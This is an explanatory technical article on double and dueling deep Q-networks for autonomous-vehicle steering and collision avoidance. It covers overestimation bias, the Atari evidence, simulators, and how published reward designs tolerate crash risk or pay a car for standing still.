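# Double and dueling deep Q-networks for vehicle steering and collision avoidance: methods, safety measures and the strength of the evidence

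## What is a deep Q-network, and what does it decide in a car?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in a description of the current situation and outputs one number for each action on a fixed list. Each number, called the action's Q-value, estimates the long-run reward if the system takes that action now. The system takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They trained it on seven Atari video games, using only the screen images and the score, and it outperformed earlier learning methods on six. Researchers have since applied it to driving, where the list of actions may be as short as "brake, steer left, steer right". Many driving studies add one or both of two refinements, double learning and the dueling architecture, which leave most of the original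 method unchanged.

### Learning from rewards

DQNs belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error instead of copying labelled examples. In a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle in its lane, the program might choose five times a second between braking, swerving into the next lane and carrying on. The *state* is the information it uses for each choice, here the gap to the stopped vehicle, the car's own speed and whether the next lane is free. If the state comes from a camera, one image shows the gap but not how fast it is closing. Mnih and colleagues had the same problem with video games, so they gave their network the last four frames together.

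After each *action* the program receives a *reward*, a number that the designers set in advance. Suppose they give 1 point for every step at full speed, nothing for a step spent braking or standing still, and minus 100 for a collision. Whether such rewards lead to safe driving is a separate problem. One simulated drive is an *episode*. In *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), an episode ended when the car reached its goal, hit something or ran out of time, and most driving studies use similar rules.

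The *discount factor*, written γ, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. It is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With the stopped vehicle 80 metres ahead, a collision is 20 steps away, so the penalty of 100 points counts as 82 at γ = 0.99 but only 12 at γ = 0.9. A lower γ therefore makes the program give less weight to distant hazards. Ronecker and Zhu (2023) used 0.99 in *Deep Q-Network Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, a study of lane changes on a simulated highway.

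The Q-value of an action is the total of these shrunken rewards if the car takes that action now and the best known actions afterwards. It therefore depends on what the car can still do after the action. Suppose that full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, so that it needs 40 metres to stop. At a gap of 80 metres, carrying on for another fifth of a second does no harm, because the car can still brake at the next step. At a gap of 42 metres, carrying on for one more step uses up 4 metres and leaves too little room to stop. The car can then avoid a collision only by changing lanes, which requires the next lane to be free.

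### The update and the target

Nobody hands the program the right Q-values. Q-learning, which Watkins published in 1989, builds them up from experience. Each time the car takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s′*, the program corrects its old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The "max" is the highest Q-value among all the actions *a′* open to the car in the new state. The learning rate α, a small positive number, sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the difference between two estimates of the same quantity, one made before the step and one that includes the reward actually received. Over many episodes, these corrections give a low value to the last step before a crash, then to the step before that, and so on back to the point where braking would still have prevented it.

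The simplest form of Q-learning uses a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action. Mnih and colleagues considered this impractical for anything like a video game, because learning about one state doesn't improve the estimates for any other. For example, gaps of 42.0 and 41.9 metres would have separate entries. A neural network replaces the table and gives similar estimates for similar states. Mnih and colleagues gave their network one output per action, so a single pass scores every action.

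Training then consists of adjusting the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between its output Q(s, a) and a target *y*. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give the DQN target as

y = r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′)

where Q⁻ is the target network, a delayed copy of the network in training. If the step ends the episode there is no next state to score, and the target is the reward alone, so for a collision y = −100.

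If the car at 42 metres carries on, it earns 1 point. If the next lane is free, the target network might give 60 as the best Q-value in the new state, so y = 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. If a lorry is in that lane, the best value might be −80, so y = −78.2. The action and the immediate reward are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the network's estimate of what happens next. This is why errors in that estimate are so harmful.

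### Target network, replay memory and exploration

Without the delayed copy, one network would supply both the estimate and the target, so every correction to the estimate would also shift the target. Ronecker and Zhu give this as the reason why plain deep Q-learning is unstable. In their study, they updated the copy to match the online network every 20,000 steps, which kept the target fixed in between. This reduces the instability but does not remove it. Their training curves still swung widely, and they picked the best policy from training instead of the last one. They also call the use of a target network "double Q-learning", a name that van Hasselt and colleagues reserve for a further change to the formula, so the name a driving paper gives its method does not always show which method it used.

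Replay memory lets a network train on past experience out of order. Successive moments of a drive are nearly identical, so training on them in sequence mostly repeats the same information. The network's choices also affect its later training data, which can create a feedback loop. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a player that currently favors moving left. Its training data soon come mostly from the left-hand side, and its estimates can get stuck or diverge. To prevent this, they stored each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state, kept the latest million records, and trained on batches of 32 drawn at random.

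The network can also learn from a stored step many times, which helps when informative events are rare, as collisions are once a car drives fairly well. But uniform random sampling is just as likely to pick a given step from an empty road as one from a near miss. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a method that samples some steps more often than others, and a DQN using it outperformed one with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

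The program needs to explore because its early Q-values are close to guesses. If its first estimate for swerving is too low and it always takes the highest-scoring action, it will never swerve and never get the experience that would correct the estimate. The usual solution is to take a random action with probability ε and the highest-scoring one otherwise. Mnih and colleagues started with ε at 1, so that every action was random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. Ronecker and Zhu lowered ε over the same range in 150,000 steps.

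### Why the training happens in simulation

A car that acts at random in front of a stopped vehicle will hit it fairly often, and the network needs examples of collisions in order to score them, so this training cannot be done on a public road. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add that running even one robotic car takes considerable money and staff, and that one car cannot collect enough data on the rare events that matter. Training also takes a lot of driving. Their own reinforcement learning experiment ran for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving, which they describe as limited in a field where hundreds of millions of steps are common.

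Four simulators turn up again and again in this literature, and each leaves out something that a real road contains.

- **CARLA** renders city streets as camera images, with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather. In the 2017 version a basic controller drove the other cars, so the awkward variety of human drivers was missing, and a pedestrian hit by a car simply vanished and was replaced elsewhere.
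- **TORCS** is a racing game with basic vehicle physics, which *RACE* (2020), a study of cooperative collision avoidance, used as its test bed. The competition manual *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013) lists sensors for the track edge and for opponents up to 200 metres away. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that TORCS has no pedestrians, intersections, cross traffic or traffic rules.
- **SUMO** moves every vehicle in a network as large as a city, using SUMO's models of car-following, lane changing and behaviour at intersections. By default a lane change is instantaneous, according to the documentation page SUMO's *SublaneModel*, so there is no steering to speak of.
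- **highway-env** is a lightweight simulator whose standard highway task in highway-env's documentation has four lanes, 50 other vehicles and a 40-second limit. Its cars follow a simple geometric model of position, speed, heading and wheel angle, set out in highway-env's *Kinematics*, and tyre friction is off unless the user asks for it.

According to the SUMO documentation, researchers who want crashes in their simulations have to disable safety checks or make the driver models less careful. A collision-avoidance study that leaves the checks on is testing those checks along with the network.

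### Two places for the network in a car

The network can work at either of two levels. At the lower level, it chooses steering and pedal values directly, often from camera images. A DQN can only choose from a finite list of actions, so designers divide the continuous range of steering and pedal positions into steps. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used CARLA and reports lists ranging from a handful of actions to 190. A longer list allows finer control and smoother driving, but it takes longer to learn because the network has more to explore.

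At the upper level, the network chooses a manoeuvre and conventional software carries it out. Ronecker and Zhu's network picks a target lane and the distance over which to reach it. A planner then fits a smooth curve to that point, and a separate formula sets the acceleration to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The network can revise its choice five times a second. Ronecker and Zhu argue for this split because control theory already handles steering and following well, without the opacity of a neural network, and because a choice of target should transfer from simulation to a real car more easily than a steering command.

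The *Actions* page of the highway-env documentation describes both levels. In one setting, the agent chooses a combination of throttle and steering angle, with three values of each by default. In another, it chooses one of five commands (lane left, lane right, faster, slower, no change), and built-in controllers translate the command into motion.

The level at which a network makes decisions affects what a study's results are evidence for. If Ronecker and Zhu's network encountered the stopped vehicle, it would decide only whether to change lane and how sharply, and any braking would come from the distance-keeping formula. Their simulated car also follows the planned curve without error. A collision-free run under those conditions is evidence that the network, planner and formula work in combination, but very little evidence about whether a DQN can steer.

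In CARLA, the lower level is much more common. Delavari and colleagues put two-tier designs in a separate group. Among the other papers they reviewed with discrete actions, 31 apply the chosen action directly and three pass it to a conventional controller. The count of 31 is probably too high, because the reviewers counted a paper as direct whenever it did not mention a controller. It also includes six papers in which the learned policy controls only speed and two in which it controls only sideways movement.

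### Value-based and actor-critic methods

A DQN is a *value-based* method, which means it learns a score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. *Actor-critic* methods train two components: an actor that outputs the action, and a critic that estimates values used to correct the actor. The actor can output any steering angle, so steering doesn't have to be divided into fixed steps. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) outputs one specific action for each state and borrows replay memory and target networks from DQN. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, so that it keeps exploring, and uses the lower of two critics' estimates to reduce overestimation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns from new driving data collected with the current policy and limits how much each update can change that policy. It works with continuous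 actions or a fixed list of actions.

Actor-critic and related policy-learning methods are more common in CARLA research than deep Q-learning. Of the 99 papers that Delavari and colleagues list by method, 50 use these methods, including 16 for PPO, 13 for SAC and 12 for DDPG, and 22 use deep Q-learning. The remaining 27 are hybrids, comparisons and less common designs, a few of which also contain a Q-network. The reviewers call PPO the dominant algorithm of its kind in autonomous driving research, although they list more papers for DQN than for PPO. They mention double learning, a dueling network or both when describing at least six of the 22 Q-learning papers. These proportions hold only for CARLA and may well differ in SUMO or highway-env, where the ready-made list of lane and speed commands suits a DQN better.

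## What do double learning and the dueling design change?

Double learning changes the formula for the training target, and the dueling design changes the last layers of the network. Researchers can add either or both to an existing DQN. Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced double DQN to reduce an upward bias in the Q-values. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dueling design to help networks learn faster in situations where the choice of action hardly matters.

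### Why the highest estimate is too high

DQN's target uses the highest estimated Q-value in the next state. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the highest one is more likely than the others to be too high. Treating it as the true value therefore makes the target too high on average, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. This error is called *overestimation*.

Suppose that *m* actions have the same true value and that each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, independently of the others. The chance that one error is below *x* is (1 + x)/2, so the chance that all of them are is that number to the power *m*. From this van Hasselt and colleagues derive the average error of the highest estimate:

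(m − 1) / (m + 1)

The bias is zero with one action, 0.5 with three and 0.8 with nine. Dividing the steering range into finer steps therefore increases the bias, at least when the extra actions are about equally good. The general rule behind this is Jensen's inequality: the average of a maximum is never lower than the maximum of the averages. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) applies this rule to Q-learning.

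The half-point bias accumulates because each target builds on Q-values in the next state, which already contain the bias from the state after that. If the maximum adds 0.5 in every state and the discount factor is 0.95, the excess *e* in a long drive settles at 9.5 points, the solution of e = 0.95 × (e + 0.5).

These errors can arise even without random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues took ten equally good actions and fitted a curve to each action's true values at a handful of states. Between those states, the curves erred in different directions, and the highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere. When they used a more flexible curve that passed through every known point, the overestimates between points got larger. Deep networks are also very flexible, and no simulator covers every combination of gap, speed and traffic.

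Overestimation does harm when it is uneven. If every Q-value were too high by the same amount, the car would still choose the same actions. For the car that is 42 metres from a stopped vehicle with a lorry in the next lane, the best Q-value after carrying on for one more step should be about −80. If errors among several equally bad actions raise the highest estimate to −50, carrying on looks 30 points better than it is, before discounting. The estimate for braking now is not raised in this way, because braking leads to states that the network may know well.

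### The double DQN target

The "max" in the DQN target chooses an action and scores it with the same estimates. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to score it. It assigns each piece of experience at random to one of the sets. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action that is overestimated in the first set is no more likely than any other action to be overestimated in the second.

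A DQN already has a second set of estimates in its target network, so double DQN uses that instead of training another network. Its target is

y = r + γ Q⁻(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′))

where "argmax" means the action with the highest Q-value in the online network Q, and Q⁻ is the target network. As an example, take a state in which three steering actions are each truly worth 10:

| | Left | Straight | Right |
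|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Online network | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Target network | 11 | 9 | 10 |

Suppose the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. DQN uses the target network's highest value, 11, and gets a target of 1 + 0.95 × 11 = 11.45. Double DQN picks the action that the online network rates highest, "right", and uses the target network's value for it, 10. Its target is 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, the true value. DQN's target is too high even though the target network's three estimates average 10.

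These numbers were chosen for convenience, and double DQN's target is not always exactly right. If the online network had rated "straight" highest, the target would have been 9.55, which is too low. When the actions are equally good and the errors are independent, targets that are too high and too low cancel out over many updates.

But the errors are not independent, because the target network is an older copy of the online network. Immediately after each copy, the two are identical, and double DQN is the same as ordinary Q-learning. To reduce this effect, van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the interval between copies in a tuned version of their method. *ADDQ* (2025) reports that a target network reduces overestimation even without double learning.

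### The dueling network

In an ordinary Q-network, a training step on "steer left" directly corrects only the output for that action. The other outputs change only through shared layers. Wang and colleagues considered this wasteful because the choice of action has no real effect on what happens next in many states, while the value of the state always matters for the training targets.

Their network splits into two branches after the shared layers. One branch outputs a single number V for the state. The other outputs an *advantage* A for each action, which expresses how much better or worse that action is than the others. The last step combines them:

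Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − mean of A over all actions

If V = 8 and the advantages of left, straight and right are (1, 0, −4), the mean advantage is −1 and the Q-values are (10, 9, 5).

Without the subtraction, the Q-values would not determine V and A. The plain sums in this example are (9, 8, 4), but V = 5 with advantages (4, 3, −1) gives the same sums. Training compares only the Q-values with targets, so no amount of data would favour one split over the other. Wang and colleagues report that the plain sum also performed poorly. With the subtraction, adding 3 to every advantage has no effect, because the mean also rises by 3. Only V can then change the average Q-value, and the second split gives (7, 6, 2) while the first gives (10, 9, 5). The subtraction never changes the order of the actions, so the advantages alone are enough to choose one.

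The formula makes V the mean of the Q-values, as *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) points out. In the example the mean is 8, while a car that chooses well can expect 10. Driving papers usually describe V as the value of the situation, however, as Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, which uses the design for lane changes. Wang and colleagues knew that V was the mean. Subtracting the highest advantage instead of the mean would have made V equal to the best Q-value, but they preferred the mean because it made training more stable. Researchers are still proposing alternatives, such as the one in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (2025), which keeps the plain sum and makes the split unique through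 regularisation.

The dueling design should suit driving because most steering choices on an open road lead to nearly the same future. Each update to V improves the estimates for all of them, whichever one the car takes. If a vehicle then appears in the next lane, the network mainly has to learn that one action has become much worse. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with Enduro, an Atari racing game, by measuring how strongly each pixel affected each branch at two moments. V depended mostly on the score and on the road near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage branch responded strongly to the image only when a car was immediately ahead.

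In the game Seaquest, a trained double DQN's values for the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the state values were about 15. A small error in such a network can reverse the order of two actions. Wang and colleagues also argue that a separate branch for the differences between actions makes such reversals less likely.

Close to a hazard, however, the value and advantage branches are less cleanly separated. Suppose that three actions are worth 10 each until one of them would cause a crash and its value falls to −100. The mean, and therefore V, drops from 10 to about −26.7, although a car that steers sensibly is no worse off than before. The advantages of the two safe actions must rise by 36.7 at the same time to keep their Q-values at 10. The case for the dueling design is therefore stronger for the many harmless states than for the few dangerous ones.

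A dueling network outputs ordinary Q-values, so it can be trained with the double DQN target without adjustment. The combination is called a dueling double deep Q-network, or D3QN. Wang and colleagues did not use that name, but they trained their Atari networks this way, so the original dueling results are D3QN results. Fang and colleagues credit D3QN with faster and more stable training, and much of the evidence for this comes from Atari games.

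### The original Atari results

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 49 games for 200 million frames, which took about a week per game. They kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for plain DQN and changed only the target. They compared the Q-values with the discounted rewards that the trained networks collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply, while double DQN stayed much more stable.

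On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with double DQN. However, the score tables show that double DQN scored lower than DQN in 18 of the 49 games, including Centipede, where the score fell from 63% to 21%.

Wang and colleagues used 57 games. They also retrained double DQN with about as many parameters as the dueling network and with the same limit on the size of each update, since that limit raises scores by itself. These are the median scores:

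| Network | Standard starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79.1% | 68.5% |
| Double DQN | 117.8% | 110.9% |
| Double DQN, retrained to match | 132.6% | 114.1% |
| Dueling network with double DQN target | 151.5% | 117.1% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison for the dueling design. It leads by 19 points with standard starts, where each game begins with a short random wait, but by only 3 points with human starts, where play begins at moments taken from an expert's game. A network can do well from standard starts partly by memorising sequences of moves, so the smaller lead is more relevant to unfamiliar situations.

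Two of the games involve traffic. In Enduro, the dueling network scored 2,258 against 1,212 for the original double DQN and 861 for the human. In Freeway, where the player crosses several lanes of traffic, double DQN scored 33 and the dueling network scored 0, the same as random play.

The number of actions also matters. Wang and colleagues tested how quickly both designs learned known Q-values in a small maze of corridors. The two designs were about equally fast with five actions, but the dueling network was faster with 10 and 20, where the additional actions did nothing. Many driving networks choose among three to five manoeuvres, and this test found no benefit with five.

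Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six improvements to DQN in *Rainbow*, then removed them one at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning, which uses several real rewards before relying on an estimate, caused a large drop in the median Atari score. Removing the dueling design made no significant difference overall, and removing double learning made only a limited one, helping in some games and hurting in others. Rainbow restricts its value estimates to between −10 and 10, which already limits overestimation, and Hessel and colleagues note that double learning might matter more without that restriction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teaching text, also describes later research finding that components can have different effects on smaller tasks. Atari scores therefore cannot show whether either change makes driving safer, so comparisons on driving tasks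 are needed.

### The bias that remains

Double learning can also underestimate the value of the best action. Suppose braking is truly worth 10 and carrying on 6, and the estimates used to choose the action rank them wrongly one time in four. If the other set of estimates scores both actions correctly on average, the result averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. This average can never exceed 10, because it mixes the best action's value with lower ones. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) identifies the separation of choosing and scoring as the root cause of this underestimation, and proposes a method with an adjustable setting that moves the bias up or down.

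Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use a two-state problem in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* to show that underestimation can sustain itself. In driving terms, a car earns 1.1 points per step in its current lane and 1 point per step in the next lane, and it cannot return after moving. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth 110 points and moving is worth 100. The estimates contain random errors of up to 1 point, far less than the 10-point difference.

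Even so, learning can stall when the estimated value of the better lane is about 100.16. The two actions then look almost equal, so the errors lead to the wrong choice 38% of the time. When that happens, the target includes the lower value of moving, which keeps the estimate near 100 and the actions looking almost equal. Ren and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times with a table instead of a neural network. After 200,000 iterations, nearly a third of the runs had not found the best solution.

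This analysis assumes independent errors, but a double DQN's errors are not independent. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured the effect in *Deep Double Q-learning* and found that double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They then trained two sets of Q-values, using each to evaluate the actions chosen by the other, as in the 2010 method, but sharing most of the network between them. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised scores in 47. Two entirely separate networks often underestimated, as the theory predicts.

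The variant with the least bias did not play best. The partly shared version improved the overall score by 31% over double DQN, and the separate networks improved it by 23%. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each separate network its own replay memory, the Q-value estimates fell further and performance became much worse. A driving study therefore can't show that its car drives better just by reporting less biased Q-values.

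Q-values can also grow far beyond any achievable return. DQN runs this risk because it combines three features: its targets contain its own estimates, updating the value of one state changes the values of others, and it learns from data collected by older policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) tested 336 combinations of settings on 57 games. Rewards were at most 1 per step and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs using Q-learning without a target network, and in about 10% of runs using double DQN's target. Plain DQN's target was also among the most stable, so much of this improvement comes from using a target network.

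None of the runs diverged without limit. Q-values often rose above a million and then came back down, but runs with impossible values tended to score worse. With the double DQN target, the share of runs with impossible values rose from 2% under uniform replay to 23% under the heaviest prioritisation. This is a concern for driving, where designers may want to replay rare near misses more often. The problem is easy to check for. If the car earns 1 point per step at full speed and the discount factor is 0.99, any Q-value above 100 is wrong.

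Most proposed corrections change the training target, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that there is less research on other influences on value learning.

### Both methods still maximise an average

Even with perfectly accurate Q-values, a D3QN would choose the action with the highest average total reward. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) explains that a Q-value is the mean of all the totals that could follow an action. That mean doesn't show how widely the totals vary, so ordinary reinforcement learning always chooses a risky action with a higher average over a safer one with a lower average. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) raises this problem for driving in particular.

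A double DQN study of a car approaching a pedestrian at an unmarked crosswalk provides realistic numbers. Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert (2021), in *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state the task as finishing quickly on the condition that no collision occurs. The reward that the network learns from is −0.01 for each time step and −10 for a collision. Suppose that, without discounting, the car has these two options:

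| | Steps to the goal | Cost of time | Crash risk | Average cost of crashes | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Carry on | 40 | 0.40 | 1 in 100 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

Braking and carrying on have equal Q-values, so the network does not favour braking, even though braking never hits the pedestrian and carrying on does so once in a hundred drives. If the risk of carrying on were 1 in 200, its Q-value would be −0.45 and the network would select it. Removing overestimation would not help, because −0.45 is the correct value. This example shows only what the reward permits; the cars that Trumpp and colleagues trained avoided every collision under most of the conditions they tested.

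The dueling design doesn't change the rule of picking the action with the highest average return either, because its two branches add up to an estimate of that same average. Learning the full range of outcomes would not be enough without a different rule for choosing. Hessel and colleagues' Rainbow network learned this range and still picked the action with the highest average.

A Q-value also does not show how much experience supports it. A value of 10 may be based on thousands of similar situations or on none. Disagreement between the online and target networks is not a reliable warning, because the target network is a recent copy of the online network, and the two can agree closely while both are wrong. A usable measure of uncertainty requires an additional component.

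Neither double learning nor the dueling design sets a limit on collision risk. A limit would exclude every action whose crash risk is above a chosen level, however much time the action saves. A penalty still allows a risky action if it saves enough time. With the crosswalk study's penalty of 10, a 1% risk of hitting the pedestrian counts as much as a delay of 10 time steps. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would make the same risk count as much as a delay of 1,000 steps.

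## Does the reward ask for safe driving?

A collision penalty, whether 10 or 1,000 points, has to be compared with everything else the car can earn, because a Q-network learns only to collect reward. A crash also usually ends the episode, so the car loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards.

Suppose that a risky action earns *b* more points now than a cautious one, and that both lead to the same future unless the car crashes. Let C be the collision penalty and F the discounted future reward that a crash forfeits. The risky action has the higher Q-value whenever its extra crash risk is below

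b / (C + F)

F can be negative. If every step carries a small penalty to encourage quick driving, a crash ends those penalties. According to the documentation page *Rewards*, highway-env forbids negative rewards because a car with no good way forward might otherwise score best by crashing early.

### The crash rates that published rewards tolerate

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely and, for nine of those, had to ask the researchers for details missing from the paper. The first four of their eight "sanity checks" reveal definite flaws: hints about how to drive, rankings of drives that people would reject, excessive tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a trained car exploits. The other four reveal warning signs, such as leaving out an outcome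 that matters or adjusting the reward until the results look good. Most or all of the rewards they tested failed each of the first three checks.

*Reward shaping* gives a network hints about how to drive. These hints help it learn when real successes are rare, but they can change which behaviour scores best. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. One, for example, penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

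Some ways of adding hints to a reward can't change which policy is best. The best-known one, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, gives each state a score Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step. If Φ is higher near the lane centre, the car gains points by approaching the centre and loses them by leaving it, so the additions cancel out over a drive. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 publications in detail, and none of the eight separated its hints from its real objective or discussed a guarantee that hints wouldn't change the best policy.

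For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate the total reward for both cars, without discounting, under nine reward functions, and the crash scored higher under seven of them. By their account, the car in the original CARLA experiment earned 1 point per metre and lost at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1 km route, crashing halfway earned about 501 points, compared with none for staying parked.

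Parking scored higher than crashing under the two remaining rewards, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each one allowed. One came from Isele and colleagues' 2018 study of junctions with blocked views. The car lost 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for getting across.

| Outcome | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
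| Waits until the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway across | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

Crossing and waiting score the same when the chance of a crash is 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%. Crossing therefore scores higher even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. With a path of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 0.11 km. The stricter of the two rewards, which was for driving through crowds, allowed one every 1.02 km.

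Knox and colleagues compared these rates with police-reported crashes. Their lowest benchmark was a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. By that estimate, these drivers would travel about 2,000 times as far between crashes as the strictest of the nine rewards requires.

The comparison is imperfect because police don't hear about every minor collision, a kilometre made up entirely of junctions is more dangerous than an average one, and the figures depend on assumed route lengths and speeds. But one crash in six crossings would be unacceptable at any junction, whatever the rate per kilometre.

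### A highway reward that trades safety for speed

Rewards with similar problems still appear in studies of double and dueling networks. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Priority Delayed Deep Double Q-Network*, trained a D3QN to choose highway manoeuvres once a second in drives of up to 30 seconds. The reward for each step was

r = −1 × collision + 0.4 × speed reward + 0.1 × (lane − 1)

and the discount factor was 0.95. The paper gives the speed reward a range of 24 to 30, which looks like the speed in metres per second. Taken literally, this would pay about 10 points per step and about 300 per drive. The reported averages are only 10 to 14 points per drive, so the study must have scaled speed to a range from 0 to 1.

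At top speed, the car then earns 0.4 points more per step than at 24 m/s. If it would otherwise finish the drive at top speed, a crash on the first of 30 steps forfeits 5.9 points of discounted speed reward, in addition to the 1-point penalty. Choosing top speed for that step, which gains 6 metres in one second, therefore raises the expected reward as long as the added risk of a crash is below about 6% (0.4/6.9). On the last step, the car has no future reward to lose, so this threshold rises to 40%.

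| What the calculation counts | First step | Ten steps left | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 5.8% | 9.9% | 40% |
| Speed and the best-paid lane | 3.5% | 6.3% | 40% |
| Speed only, with no end at 30 seconds | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

On a four-lane road, the lane term as printed adds up to 0.3 points per step. A crash therefore forfeits more reward, which lowers the tolerated risk early in the drive.

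The last row applies if training does not treat the time limit as a real ending. In the highway-env code, a crash "terminates" an episode and the time limit "truncates" it. A program that uses this distinction adds the estimated value of further driving when time runs out. Li and colleagues do not state which treatment they used. In either case, their network receives the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles but not the elapsed time, so its inputs do not distinguish the first step from the last. It would have to learn some average of the values in a table row.

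All these figures assume that the rest of the drive is fast and free of crashes. If it is slower or more dangerous, the car loses less future reward by crashing, so the tolerated risk is higher.

The weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 are also the defaults in highway-env, whose documentation states that the project does not try to solve the problem of choosing a realistic reward. The current defaults also rescale each reward to lie between 0 and 1, which gives the car points for every second without a crash and so makes survival more valuable. Under the first row's assumptions, rescaling would cut the tolerated risk on the first step from 5.8% to 1.9%. Li and colleagues appear not to have rescaled their rewards. If they had, every crash-free step would have earned at least 0.67 points, and their plain DQN, which averaged 22.8 steps per drive, would have scored about 15 instead of the reported 12.5.

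### Rewards that pay a car for standing still

In *A Novel Approach to Autonomous Driving*, Khlifi, Othmani and Kherallah (2025) trained a double DQN in CARLA with a simpler reward. The car loses 20 points for a collision, earns 5 for each step without one, and receives 250 if it lasts 30 seconds. The paper describes the task as following a route to a destination, but the printed reward has no term for speed, progress or arrival.

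A car that stands still for 30 seconds would therefore earn as much as one that drives perfectly. Three of its six actions slow it down, so it can probably stop, although another vehicle might still hit it. The training code may contain something that the paper leaves out, but the reward as printed makes standing still one of the best policies, and perhaps the easiest to learn. The paper's results are reward curves, without distances or speeds, and a car that had learned to stand still would also produce a rising curve.

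This reward scores parking higher than crashing, so it would pass the check that seven of Knox and colleagues' nine rewards failed. It would also look infinitely cautious on their scale of kilometres per crash, because driving never scores better than parking, however small the crash risk, but that scale only makes sense for a reward that gives the car a reason to drive.

The 20-point penalty for a crash also has limited influence. It equals the reward for four crash-free steps, while a long series of such steps is worth up to 500 points with the study's discount factor of 0.99. Early in a drive, the main deterrent is therefore the loss of future reward.

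More detailed rewards can have the same flaw. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used CARLA reward for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full reward. Lights in CARLA are red most of the time, and some cars learned to stay still through a green light and wait for the next red. This behavior eventually disappeared in many training runs, but the final policies still slowed the car as it approached green lights.

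Researchers can close the loophole by penalizing standing still. In *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), persistent low speed ends the episode, and a collision loses 500 points, while reaching the goal earns 200. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts a "dangerous stoppage" as an accident and deducts 10 points, the same as for a collision. Such a rule should exclude emergency stops, or the car loses as many points for braking to a halt as for the crash this prevents.

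### Larger penalties and over-cautious driving

A larger collision penalty would reduce the risk that the reward tolerates. In Li and colleagues' reward, the penalty would have to rise from 1 point to about 4,000 to lower the tolerated risk on the first step from 5.8% to 0.01%. The Q-network would then have to output values in the thousands for dangerous states and still rank safe actions that differ by less than half a point.

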